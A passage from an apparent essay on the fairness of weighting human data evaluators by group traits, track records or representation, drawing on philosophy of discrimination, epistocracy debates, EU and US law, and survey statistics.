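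Knowing someone's group can even help a developer treat that person as an individual. Eidelson argues that if racial bias has distorted the record of someone's achievements, a decision-maker who ignores race will misread that record. Suppose the gold items contain slang that Ben's group rarely hears and that never appears in the real work. Ben's 18 right answers then show more skill than Ana's 18, and the developer should raise Ben's estimate.

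The claim to individual treatment is therefore a good argument against ignoring Ben's record or refusing to let him build one, but a weak argument against combining an accurate group average with a record the developer has taken seriously.

### When a developer doubts someone's word

When Ben marks a dose as wrong, the developer must decide how far to believe him. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, identifies a wrong that can occur here, in which a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. To show that the lower weight given to his judgments is a testimonial injustice, Ben would have to show that the developer believes him less than he deserves and that prejudice against his group is the reason.

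*Accurate stereotypes* (Smith, 2025) sets out Fricker's conditions, and neither is easy to show here. The first is that the estimate is too low, which is hard to say of 82.5 per cent when the evidence supports that figure. The second is that the hearer relies on a stereotype that resists counter-evidence because of some emotional investment. A developer who measures the averages and revises them when new results arrive has no such investment. Fricker's definition therefore does not cover the case as it stands.

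A developer who uses a true average may still be prejudiced, because someone can hold a true belief and be determined to keep it whatever the evidence. If Ben's group later improved and the developer refused to measure it again out of dislike, the refusal would show that the developer had been prejudiced all along. A developer who forgot to update the figure would be careless rather than prejudiced, although Ben's weight would be the same.

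Some philosophers want a wider definition of testimonial injustice. Luzzi argues in *Testimonial Injustice Without Credibility Deficit (or Excess)* that a speaker can suffer it even when the hearer gives them exactly the credibility they merit. In a later paper, Luzzi describes such a case, in which several prejudices operate together. Under this definition, Ben would no longer need to show that his weight is too low, but he would still need to find a prejudice.

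The philosopher Katherine Puddifoot thinks that people can use accurate stereotypes without prejudice and still cause harm. In response, Smith suggests that the prejudice may lie in the context in which someone uses a stereotype. On that view, a developer's choice of what to measure could be prejudiced even if every figure were true. For example, the developer might compare evaluators by nationality because of a suspicion about foreigners, and never check whether accuracy varies more with the time of day.

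Smith also asks whether such stereotypes are accurate for the people and setting they are applied to. An average of 75 per cent may be correct for everyone from Ben's country who joined the platform last year, but not for those who passed this year's entrance test.

If the definition of prejudice were widened to cover every harmful use of a true average, the word would no longer distinguish a bigot from a careful statistician. Smith's proposal avoids this by requiring a fault in how a person uses the average. But if the developer compared all the available traits and had no suspicion to confirm, Ben may have a grievance without having suffered a testimonial injustice.

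### Higher stakes and stronger evidence

The historian John Hope Franklin recalled in his memoir that a woman at his club mistook him for a member of staff. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, points out that the example still works even if nearly all the other Black men in the building are staff. Many people feel that the woman should not have made the guess, however probable it was.

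One explanation is moral encroachment, the view that moral considerations affect how much evidence a belief needs. Basu (2019), in *Radical moral encroachment*, argues that the standard can shift with the moral stakes, including the risk of wronging someone by what one believes about them. Bolinger argues that people who rely on such generalisations accept a claim without adequate justification, given the costs of a mistake. Applied to Ben, the argument runs as follows:

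1. The worse it would be to accept a false claim about someone, the more evidence one needs before accepting it.
2. Wrongly treating a competent person as unreliable because of race or sex is a serious harm.
3. A group average is not strong enough evidence to justify that risk.
4. The developer should therefore not accept, on that evidence, that Ben is unreliable.

A developer who only weights Ben's votes can answer that this does not require believing he is a poor evaluator, because a weight reflects a degree of confidence. *Explaining Evidential Asymmetries* describes a view on which statistical evidence can contribute to a rational degree of confidence but cannot justify full belief. On that view, the developer could give Ben a weight of 1.55 without being entitled to conclude that he is a poor evaluator.

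The philosopher Sarah Moss applies moral encroachment to probabilistic opinions as well, so her version also covers a developer's numerical estimates. She holds that someone who judges a person by a statistic may have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person could be an exception. The estimate of Ben's accuracy arguably accounts for that possibility already, because it averages over all the levels of accuracy he might have.

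A cut-off makes the argument much stronger. If the developer admits only evaluators with an estimate of at least 85 per cent, Ana gets in and Ben does not. Yet on the same figures, there is a 37 per cent chance that Ben is right at least 85 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Ana. The developer has excluded him because his accuracy is supposedly below 85 per cent, which is only 63 per cent likely to be true. Seven more correct answers in a row would raise his estimate above the cut-off, so a developer who takes the risk of error seriously can easily test him further.

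Bolinger also argues that demographic generalisations expose group members to a disproportionate share of the risk of error. In this example, everyone with a score of 18 whom the cut-off wrongly excludes belongs to Ben's group. The harm grows if other platforms use the same average. Hinsch makes a related point that people can find work elsewhere if a few employers reject them unfairly, but not if nearly all employers do.

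Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment altogether. *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), an episode of the podcast Journal Entries, presents her view that people should follow the evidence wherever it leads. She holds that racist beliefs are irrational because the evidence does not support them or because people reason badly about statistics. On her view, if Ben's estimate follows from good evidence, its moral consequences cannot make it irrational. The developer may still have moral reasons not to act on the estimate, so someone who agrees with Gardiner could want Ben to get the extra seven items.

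High stakes do not always count against using a group trait. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* discusses racial generalisations where high moral stakes seem to make the resulting beliefs easier to justify. Patients also have a stake in how much a developer trusts Ben. If Ben approves a fatal dose and Ana objects, a developer who gives them equal weight to be fair to Ben puts a patient at greater risk. Moral encroachment alone does not settle how to compare that risk with the risk of wronging Ben.

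*Beyond accuracy* places the problem in how statistics are used. An accurate generalisation can still mislead if someone applies it to new cases where the conditions behind it no longer hold. Ben's group may average 75 per cent only because its members have been working from badly translated instructions. The figure is accurate, but it will be a poor guide once the developer fixes the translation. *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*, a thesis on Moss's account, similarly objects that most supporters of moral encroachment assume the statistics are good evidence without examining their reliability. Ben has a sound objection here, because a developer who does not know why his group averages 75 per cent cannot tell whether the figure applies to the next task.

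### Adding to an earlier wrong

Suppose the developer does know that Ben's group averages 75 per cent because the state gave its children worse schools. The average is then accurate because of an injustice.

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, addresses cases like this. Past injustice can make data inaccurate, and better data will then help. But past injustice can also produce real differences in skill, health or wealth, and more accurate measurement only records those differences more faithfully. Hellman distinguishes three duties that past injustice might create: to build fairer institutions, to compensate victims, and to observe limits in one's own dealings with them. The case for Ben depends on the third duty.

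In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) summarises Hellman's principle that a person wrongs the victim of an earlier injustice by taking that injustice, or its effects, as a reason for doing something that leaves the victim even worse off. The gap between the groups is an effect of unequal schooling, so the developer compounds that injustice by taking the gap as a reason to give Ben less influence or less work.

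Starr reports that when someone dies through another's fault, American courts commonly base the family's compensation on earnings tables for the victim's race and sex. A Black girl's family typically receives much less than the family of an otherwise identical white boy, because Black women have on average earned less than white men. The practice is open to objection even when the tables are correct, because past unfairness is one reason for the difference in earnings.

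The argument applies less clearly to Ben. If poor schooling did harm him, he has overcome it, at least on these 20 items, and the developer reintroduces the disadvantage by using the group average. If he went to an excellent school, he is not a victim of that injustice. He can object that the developer judges him by a deprivation he never suffered, but that is again the claim to be treated as an individual.

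The principle also applies to individual tests. Imagine that Carl, another member of Ben's group, gets 12 of 20 items right because his school taught him badly. A developer who gives Carl less weight because of that score uses an effect of injustice as a reason to make him worse off, even though no group average is involved. So the argument gives a developer no clear reason to prefer track records to group traits. If the argument were decisive, the developer would also have to trust Carl about drug doses as much as anyone else.

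The argument is more plausible if compounding an injustice is one consideration among several. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* draws on a passage about a practice that carries earlier discrimination into the present, and the passage makes an exception for what "safety and efficiency require". Giving Carl less say about doses could fall under that exception. Group weights are harder to defend this way because they may barely raise accuracy on a panel of five.

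Eidelson thinks Hellman should look instead at a decision's future effect on inequalities that follow race, sex and other visible identities. Such inequalities do special damage because they feed stereotypes and concentrate hardship in communities that are already isolated. The objection would hold even if an all-knowing employer could pick the candidates who really were best. On this view, a weight that doesn't affect Ben's pay matters little, but shutting his group out of well-paid medical tasks could matter a great deal. The view also treats Carl's case consistently, since an accurate individual test can widen the same inequality, but it makes the complaint more society's than Ben's.

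Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, doubts that a group's disadvantage is always unjust. On this view, losing out on one benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. People within each group also differ, so Ben may be wealthy and Ana poor even if his group is worse off on average. This is a good reason not to judge justice by averages alone, but it does little to justify the disadvantage if members of Ben's group do worse at school, at work and on the platform.

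### Why a degree seems different

Now suppose Ana and Ben differ in whether they have a pharmacy degree. Their scores, the group averages and the weights are the same as before. Far fewer people would object, although the developer still judges Ben partly by how other people performed.

Choice is one possible explanation, but it does not fit every case. Ana chose to study pharmacy, whereas nobody chooses their race. A degree also reflects what a person has done with their life, which is the kind of evidence decision-makers should consider on Eidelson's account. But people can choose a religion or a political party too, and the fact that Methodists could convert would not excuse a developer who discounted their votes on drug doses. Young drivers do not choose their age, yet Hinsch notes that people do not regard their higher insurance premiums as unjustified discrimination.

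*The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* helps explain the exception for religion. In it, Moreau argues that discrimination often denies people a freedom they have a right to, the freedom to deliberate about their own lives. People should be able to choose a faith without wondering how it will affect their standing at work, but they have no similar claim to be trusted about medicines they haven't studied.

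Causal relevance explains more than choice does. People learn about doses from pharmacy courses, not from their race or sex. Hinsch describes the underlying concern as a requirement to assess people by attributes that determine performance, so a history degree would be a poor reason to give Ana more weight, even if she had chosen it just as freely. Knowing the cause also gives the developer some reason to expect the average to hold on new items. Ben may know the common drugs in the test as well as Ana does, but her training probably covered rare ones that the test left out.

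Causal relevance does not settle every case, because traits such as race can affect what people know through their experiences. Someone who has been called a slur may have learned from experience how people use it. Race can then be a rough indicator of relevant knowledge, but the study of slurs by Chance and colleagues suggests that it is an unreliable one. Hinsch also questions whether gender should always be excluded when it is only one predictor among many. Women who handle credit more carefully than men, for example, may lose out if a lender ignores their sex.

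The remaining explanation is access, since anyone may apply to study pharmacy but nobody can change their ancestry. Yet tuition fees, poor schools and family duties keep many people from studying it. Hinsch observes that much social disadvantage stems from background and educational record, which standard lists of protected traits leave out. A degree requirement can therefore pass on the effects of the unequal schooling that troubles Hellman, and it seems fair partly because people are used to it. A free exam on drug doses would be open to more people and measure the skill directly.

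Moreau also considers access to basic goods, meaning what a person needs in order to be, and be seen as, the equal of others. One labelling job is hardly such a good, but regular paid work might be for someone who lives where there are few other jobs.

Of the three explanations, causal relevance best accounts for the difference between a pharmacy degree and race, but it doesn't explain the insult. Eidelson points out that some acts are disrespectful because of what people in a society understand them to mean. Giving Ben a lower weight because of his race, unlike doing so because he lacks a pharmacy degree, would recall a long history of treating people like him as less credible, even if both averages are equally accurate.

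How the developer uses a trait also matters. *You are not worth the risk*, a paper on how organisations select applicants, finds this kind of statistical discrimination morally undesirable but argues that its morality depends on the organisation's purpose, the level of detail, and whether the practice is open and benefits applicants in some way. A developer could tell Ben which traits affect his weight and offer him more gold items, so that his own answers count for more.

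### What the law adds

European law restricts the traits a developer may use, even if the group averages are accurate. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data about health or sexual orientation, and data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership. Exceptions include explicit consent. Sex, age and education are not on that list, though anti-discrimination laws may cover them.

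The EU's Platform Work Directive adds protection for people who work through digital platforms. Internet Policy Review's *A window of opportunity at risk* puts their number at more than 28 million. Article 7 bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions or religion, among other things, from personal data. This ban protects the self-employed as well as employees. The directive also creates a rebuttable presumption of employment, so a platform may have to prove that a worker is not its employee, according to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

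The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits, or if they evaluate workers' performance. A 2026 amendment delayed the duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. A system that kept medical tasks from Ben because of his group could be high-risk, while one that only weighted his votes might not be.

US law gives employees a stronger complaint than Ben has under most of the philosophical accounts. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The generalisation was accurate, but the Court read Title VII of the Civil Rights Act as requiring employers to treat employees as individuals. Starr shows that the Court has repeatedly rejected accurate generalisations as a defence of race or sex discrimination, although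 medicine and the courts themselves still rely on them. Requiring a degree can also breach Title VII if it disproportionately excludes a racial group and has no adequate connection with the job.

However, Title VII protects employees, and many evaluators are independent contractors. To decide which they are, courts consider how much control the company has over the work, as well as what the contract calls them. Section 1981, an older federal statute, bars racial discrimination in contracts and covers contractors too, but it does not cover sex discrimination. If Ana and Ben were contractors and the developer weighted their votes by sex, Ben might have no claim under federal employment law, though some state and city laws offer broader protection.

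## Whether better judges should have more say

A weight that does not wrong Ben may still harm people who have never rated a chatbot's answers. Evaluators often stand for other people, such as patients, users or a community. When a developer gives one group of evaluators more weight, everyone who shares that group's outlook gains influence over the AI system, and everyone else loses some. Political philosophers have similarly long debated whether citizens who judge better should have more votes in elections.

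### Mill's extra votes for the educated

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted nearly every adult to have a vote and educated people to have more than one. He argued from three premises:

1. Everyone with a stake in a joint decision is entitled to a say in it, but not necessarily an equal say.
2. When people disagree about something that concerns them all, the better judgment deserves more weight.
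3. Educated people have better judgment on average.
4. Educated people should therefore have more votes.

On questions with right answers, the log-odds formula supports the second premise. The third premise is about group averages, as Mill acknowledged. He thought it impossible to tell which of two individuals is wiser, but possible to compare people "in bodies and in numbers". Because there was no reliable national examination, he proposed using occupation as a rough test. He wrote that bankers were likely to be more intelligent than tradesmen, and foremen more intelligent than ordinary labourers. He rejected wealth as a test, except as a stopgap, because it depends more on luck than on merit.

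Mill required that even the poorest person be able to earn the extra votes by passing an open examination. He thought it unjust to grant them on general presumptions and then refuse them "to direct proof". The same reasoning supports offering Ben more gold items. Mill also insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else. The log-odds formula has no such limit, so one evaluator can decide every vote.

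Besides caring about accuracy, Mill feared that manual workers, who would form a majority, would pass laws in their own interest. He also thought equal voting was wrong in principle, because it implies that ignorance is entitled to as much power as knowledge. Many interpreters think he proposed plural voting as a temporary measure, but *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) disputes this.

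### Brennan's right to a competent decision

The modern case for rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, owes most to the American philosopher Jason Brennan. Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts with a jury that ignores the evidence and convicts. He argues that a government should not enforce the verdict, even if it happens to be correct, because the jurors reached it incompetently. He then extends the point to elections:

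1. It is unjust to force high-stakes decisions on people unless competent people make those decisions in a competent way.
2. Elections lead to such decisions.
3. Many voters are incompetent.
4. Letting everyone vote is therefore unjust, and letting only competent citizens vote would be less so.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Brennan argued that epistocracy may be better than democracy and that it is time to try it. He does not claim that restricted voting would be fully just. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he blamed voters' ignorance on incentives, not stupidity. A single vote has almost no chance of changing the result, so people gain little by studying the issues.

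Moraro (2018), in *Against Epistocracy*, objects that Brennan confuses competence with trustworthiness. A well-informed voter may know which policy is best for the country and still vote for one that benefits them more personally. The premise about force also applies less clearly to AI, because a dissatisfied user can often switch to another chatbot, though it applies better to a patient whose hospital relies on a chatbot.

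### Estlund's demographic objection

Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), grants that education improves political judgment, but argues that this doesn't justify giving educated people extra votes, because they may differ from other people in more than their education. If racists were more likely than others to seek an education, and remained racist afterwards, their racism could cancel out the benefit of what they had learned. Where educated people are disproportionately white, wealthy or male, the biases that come with that background could have the same effect. Estlund calls this the demographic objection.

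If educated people's similar lives have left them with the same blind spot, giving them extra votes will make its effects worse. This objection holds even if they sincerely want what is best for everyone and each judges most questions better than the average citizen.

One remedy is to give the extra votes only to a sample of educated people that matches the population by race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who replies that the sample may not match the population by religion. The organisers can check and correct that. The doubter then suspects that the sample contains too many racists, which nobody could realistically test. Estlund calls this a latent feature. Finally, the doubter says only that some harmful feature that nobody has noticed may go along with education. Estlund calls this a conjectural feature. His example is that educated people might be more sexually frustrated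 than others and therefore vote for puritanical laws.

Estlund assumes that political power needs a justification that nobody could reasonably reject, so a reasonable objection counts even if it is mistaken. He would dismiss as unreasonable a complaint that a voting system gives too much power to fairies. But literacy tests once kept poor Black people in the American South from voting, so it is not unreasonable to suspect hidden bias in a new scheme that favours the educated.

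Estlund's argument depends heavily on this strict standard of justification. Someone who judges voting systems only by their results would want evidence that the hidden bias exists and outweighs the benefits of education. Estlund also accepts that his argument cannot be used to defend equal voting, since a claim that ordinary voters have special insight is open to the same doubts.

### Brennan's reply

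In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy*, Brennan (2020) answers that existing democracies have the same problem. Advantaged people vote at higher rates than disadvantaged people, even where voting is compulsory, so critics should compare systems rather than reject epistocracy outright.

He thinks two kinds of epistocracy would favour advantaged groups less than democracy does. In an enfranchisement lottery, the state picks citizens at random and pays them to learn about the issues, and only they may vote. In enlightened preference voting, everyone votes, takes a test of political knowledge and provides demographic details. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if everyone were well informed. A developer could do something similar by estimating how each group's members would answer if they all had perfect scores on gold items.

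Brennan ranks eight systems by how well they avoid the demographic objection. His two proposals come first and second, and compulsory voting for everyone comes third. Mill's extra votes come seventh, and restricted suffrage, which Brennan defended in 2011, comes last.

### Ingham and Wiens on hidden causes

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (2021), argue that the problem extends far beyond race, class and gender. Supporters of epistocracy reason that because knowledge makes a person more likely to vote correctly, people with knowledge must be more likely to vote correctly than people without it. Ingham and Wiens compare this to arguing that because statins reduce the risk of heart disease, people who take statins must have a lower risk than people who don't. But people take statins because their risk is high, and it may still be above average when they are on the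 drug.

Whatever leads people to acquire political knowledge may also make their judgment worse. Since one vote rarely decides an election, many people who study politics may do so because they enjoy defending their own side. They may read mostly what confirms their views. A knowledge test would select these partisans, and their bias could outweigh what they know.

A knowledge test can give more power to the people who are more often wrong, even if they are not prejudiced or selfish. Suppose a minority distrusts a party because of its racist past, and that party happens to have the worse policies this time for unrelated reasons. Members of the minority will tend to vote correctly, however little they know about the policies. But if the majority has had better access to education, the test will give its members more power.

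Enlightened preference voting does not remove the problem, because statisticians can adjust only for traits they have recorded. Among people of the same race, age and income, some score perfectly on the test and others don't, and whatever explains the difference may also affect how they vote. The lottery avoids the problem if everyone selected takes the training and then votes. In Brennan's version they must also pass a test, which can bring the bias back.

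Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has good reason to expect knowledgeable people to vote better, but they don't conclude that such people vote worse. They still think engineers should choose between two bridge designs, since the other traits engineers share probably don't affect that choice.

A developer with gold items can measure evaluators' accuracy directly, including the effects of any hidden bias. Supporters of epistocracy must infer voters' accuracy from their knowledge, because there is no agreed list of correct votes. The objection from hidden bias is therefore strong against weighting evaluators by their degrees, or by general competence on moral questions, but much weaker against weighting them by their track records. Still, a track record averages many questions, so it can conceal a bias that affects only a few of them.

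### Twenty questions about a rash

Suppose five evaluators check a chatbot's answers about symptoms. Two are medical graduates who learned from textbooks that show diseases mostly on pale skin. The other three have no medical training but come from a community where most people have dark skin. Of every 1,000 questions, 20 are about how a rash looks on dark skin.

The graduates are right on 90 per cent of the other 980 questions but always wrong on these 20. The other three evaluators are right on 70 per cent of the 980 and 90 per cent of the 20. Apart from the graduates' shared mistake, everyone errs independently.

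Overall, each graduate is right 88.2 per cent of the time and each of the others 70.4 per cent. Their log-odds weights are 2.01 and 0.87, so the two graduates together can outvote the other three.

| Expected number of correct results | Equal votes | Reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 980 ordinary questions | 914 | 932 |
| 20 questions about dark skin | 15 | 0 |
| All 1,000 questions | 929 | 932 |

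The weights change the result only when both graduates disagree with all three of the others. This happens on about 25 of the ordinary questions, where the graduates are usually right, and on about 15 of the questions about dark skin, which are the ones that equal votes would have settled correctly.

A developer who looked only at total accuracy would keep the weights. Gold items might not reveal the mistake either, because a random set of 50 has a 36 per cent chance of containing no question about dark skin. A developer who suspected the problem could score those questions separately and give the graduates less weight on them. But this works only for blind spots that someone has thought of, and nobody has thought of Estlund's conjectural features. The numbers are invented, and the loss would be smaller if the graduates sometimes recognised the rash.

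Brennan's own jury argument counts against the weights in this case. He holds that a defendant need not accept an incompetent verdict just because the same jurors decided other cases well. A patient with dark skin could likewise object that the graduates' accuracy about other people is no reason to trust them about this rash.

### More weight for people who know a harm at first hand

A developer could instead use group traits to favour people who have experienced the harm in question. Standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1980s onwards, offers a reason to do so. Its central claim is that disadvantaged people are often better placed to understand how society treats them than people who benefit from that treatment. For example, a live-in servant has to learn what her employers want and how they think, while they can manage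 without knowing much about her life.

The claim applies only to particular subjects, so a servant's experience would not make her a better judge of drug doses. Standpoint theorists commonly hold that people gain this understanding by reflecting on their experience, often together, and not just by belonging to a group. Group membership is therefore an imperfect sign of insight, just as a degree is an imperfect sign of competence. Estlund adds that injustice can also impair its victims' judgment, so he rejects giving them extra votes for their special insight on the same grounds that he rejects extra votes for the educated.

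Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, apply a similar idea to offensive text. They argue that members of the group a text targets are typically well suited to judge whether it is harmful, because they are most affected and probably have the most relevant experience.

The researchers built a system from two language models. One predicts which group a comment targets. The other predicts how offensive a given evaluator will find the comment, from 0 to 4, using the evaluator's traits and answers to a survey about online life. Together they predict how evaluators from the targeted group would rate the comment. The typical error for the group's average rating was 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the evaluators.

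Identifying the targeted group was harder. Of 100 comments the researchers labelled by hand, the system named exactly the right groups for 58 and was at least partly right for 81. When it misidentifies the group, the developer consults the predicted opinions of the wrong people.

The experiment tests only how well a model can predict what members of a group will say. Despite the paper's title, it does not test whether the majority is wrong about harm. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed. They recommend using the predictions to decide where to collect more opinions from a community, not as a replacement for asking its members.

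An evaluator's beliefs may matter more than their group membership. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Five posts were anti-Black, five contained swearing, and five used African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans.

People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), while those who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm tended to find them more racist (0.53). Race made much less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. They also did not differ significantly in how offensive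 they found the posts in African American English. In a second study, with 173 people and 571 posts, conservatives rated posts in that dialect as more offensive and more racist than liberals did.

Sap and colleagues also examined Perspective API, a widely used system that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot study.

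These results suggest that giving Black evaluators more weight would change the ratings of anti-Black posts only a little. Weighting evaluators by their attitudes would change the ratings more, but it comes close to choosing the answer in advance, because people who think hate speech does great harm will rate hateful posts more severely. A developer who has already decided that racist beliefs should not influence the labels could say so openly in the guidelines.

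The findings of Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) and Chance and colleagues (2026), described earlier, suggest that group membership is an even weaker guide to what one person thinks.

### Whether the two uses can be treated differently

If a developer refuses to give educated people extra weight because they may share a hidden bias, it cannot consistently give affected people extra weight for their superior insight. Estlund's doubts apply to both claims that one group judges better than another. The developer needs another reason to treat the two groups differently.

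Giving some people more say is sometimes justified because the question is about them. If a developer wants to know whether members of a group feel demeaned by a comment, their answers are the facts the developer is looking for. Counting only their answers does not imply that they are wiser than anyone else, so the demographic objection does not apply. It does apply if the question is whether the comment does harm overall, because members would then be judging more than their own reactions.

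People can also deserve more say because they have more to lose. Mill held that a person may decide matters that concern only them, even if someone else is much wiser. Few questions about AI outputs concern only one group, but some concern one group far more than others. This argument depends on what people have at stake rather than how well they judge, so it too avoids the demographic objection. However, it may apply to several groups at once. For example, a strict slur filter protects some members of a group but deletes the posts of others who have reclaimed the word, so both have a stake in the rule.

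One can therefore give extra weight to affected people but not to educated people, provided the weight reflects what the affected people feel or stand to lose. But that weight does not make the answers to factual questions more accurate. In the rash example, the evaluators from the community deserve more weight on the 20 questions because they are right more often, which a developer can confirm with gold items. The graduates deserve more weight on most of the other questions for the same reason.

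Extra weight for educated evaluators is easier to justify in one respect than extra weight for a targeted group, because developers can test and revise it, at least on factual questions. If a developer starts by trusting pharmacists more about doses, it can use gold items, which have known answers, to find out whether that trust was misplaced, and a layperson who does well on them can earn the same weight. The developer can't use gold items to test whether a targeted group has too much weight on whether a chatbot should repeat a slur, but it can survey more of the group's members to check whether the evaluators' reactions are typical.

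The idea of consent gives some support to giving affected people more say. If every group has more say about insults aimed at it, everyone gets the same protection, whereas favouring the educated on every question always benefits the same people. Members of a majority may still object, because they are targeted less often and would seldom benefit.

Evaluators may consent to their own weights by signing a contract, but that is not enough, because they cannot consent on behalf of the users or communities they represent. In his newspaper article, Brennan proposes that citizens could choose the voter exam democratically, because it is easier to say what makes a good voter than to answer hard questions about trade. A developer could similarly ask a representative sample of those users and communities to choose the weighting rule by equal votes, before anyone knows which outputs it would affect.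 The developer would also have to ask the targeted group, since its members may not want a few evaluators, or a model's predictions, to stand in for them.

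## Weights that protect small groups, and what they cost

The people who label data seldom match the people an AI system will serve, so a developer who counts every evaluator once may still give a small group too little say. Representation weights correct this. Each member of a group gets the weight

group's share of the population / group's share of the evaluators

Unlike a reliability weight, it is the same for the most careful member of a group and the most careless.

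Suppose 90 majority and 10 minority evaluators represent a population in which the two groups are equally large. Each majority evaluator gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each minority evaluator gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each group then has half the total vote, but the minority's half comes from only ten people.

### How much ten people can tell a developer

Survey statisticians measure the cost of unequal weights by the effective sample size:

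(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

In this example, the effective sample size is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or 36 before rounding the weights. The 100 evaluators provide as much information as 36 people from a pool that already matched the population. If opinion is evenly divided, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to 16.

CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, traces the calculation to work by Kish in 1965. According to *A design effect measure for calibration weighting in single-stage samples*, Kish intended it for weights that vary for reasons other than statistical efficiency, and unequal weights can be efficient when some groups' answers vary much more than others'. For example, if the ten minority evaluators nearly always agreed, the figure of 36 would be too pessimistic.

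Hiring more evaluators helps much only if they come from the minority group. Ten more minority evaluators would raise the effective sample size from 36 to 65. Ten more majority evaluators would raise it only to 36.4, and no number of them could raise it above 40.

On a single item, the weights may add more error than they remove. Without them, the pool's result is wrong by 0.4 times the gap between the groups, because the minority has 10 per cent of the votes instead of 50. If each group is almost evenly divided, weighting reduces the typical error only when that gap exceeds about 17 percentage points. Smaller gaps can still matter over thousands of items, because the bias remains while random errors partly cancel out if different people judge different items.

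In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested such weights on training data. They simulated a population split equally between people who readily call tweets offensive and people who don't. In one dataset, each tweet had three labels from the first group and six from the second, so they copied the first group's labels so that both groups had six.

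For offensive language, a model trained on the copied labels predicted the share of people who would object about as well as one trained on a balanced pool. A model trained without the copies made worse predictions as the two types of people grew further apart. The models barely differed in how accurately they chose between "offensive" and "not offensive", so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, copying clearly helped only on the most disputed tweets. The simulation had only two types of people, and group membership explained all the difference between them. With real evaluators, weights reduce bias only if the traits used to set them are related to the answers.

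### When the two kinds of weight conflict

In an earlier example, careful minority evaluators scored 0.68 and careful majority evaluators 0.95, because the developer treated the majority's view as correct. The table applies the resulting reliability weights to the pool of 100.

| Method | Majority evaluator's weight | Minority evaluator's weight | Minority's share of the total vote |
|---|---|---|---|
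| Equal votes | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Representation weights | 0.56 | 5 | 50% |
| Reliability weights | 2.94 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Both, multiplied | 1.64 | 3.77 | 20% |

The same minority evaluator counts nine times as much as a majority evaluator under one method and about a quarter as much under the other. Multiplying the two weights doesn't settle the conflict, because it gives the minority a fifth of the vote, a share that nobody chose and that depends on how often the groups disagree.

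*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a reliability weight that penalises dissenters less. All evaluators start with the same weight, which rises, up to a ceiling, when they agree with the weighted majority and falls when they disagree. The weights of evaluators who agree more often than not drift towards the ceiling, so people who agree 68 and 95 per cent of the time should end up with similar weights. The ceiling doesn't help someone who disagrees on most items, and it lets a mediocre evaluator count as much as an excellent one.

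A developer who wants both kinds of weight could instead estimate care with NUTMEG, or with gold items that neither group disputes.

### Careless and false members of a small group

A representation weight applies to a person's mistakes as well as their opinions. If two of the ten minority evaluators click at random, they control 10 per cent of the vote, whereas two careless majority evaluators would control about 1 per cent. A majority evaluator who falsely claims to belong to the minority multiplies their influence by nine.

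Even one honest person can visibly affect a result. Miller (2016), in *Illinois African-American Republican teen blamed for huge national poll skew*, quotes figures on a US election poll run by the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times. A 19-year-old Black supporter of Donald Trump sometimes had 30 times the average weight, enough to improve Trump's margin by one point in a panel of about 3,000. The Los Angeles Times replied in *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn't distorting the polling averages* (2016) that weighting did not fully explain why its poll differed from others.

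In online polls that anyone can join for a reward, people often lie about which groups they belong to. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) examines people who rush through surveys without trying to answer truthfully. They disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers especially want to recruit those groups. In a 2022 experiment, Pew asked people in an opt-in poll whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Among those who said they were Hispanic, 24 per cent said yes, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

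Checking identities can increase error by removing valid respondents, as matching people to voter files did when Pew Research Center tested three screening methods. Evaluators on a labelling platform have a similar incentive to lie about a group trait if it gives them access to more work, so a developer should probably not announce which groups it is short of.

### Choosing a jury

Instead of weighting the votes it has, a developer can decide who should have a say and predict what those people would answer. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, do this in four steps:

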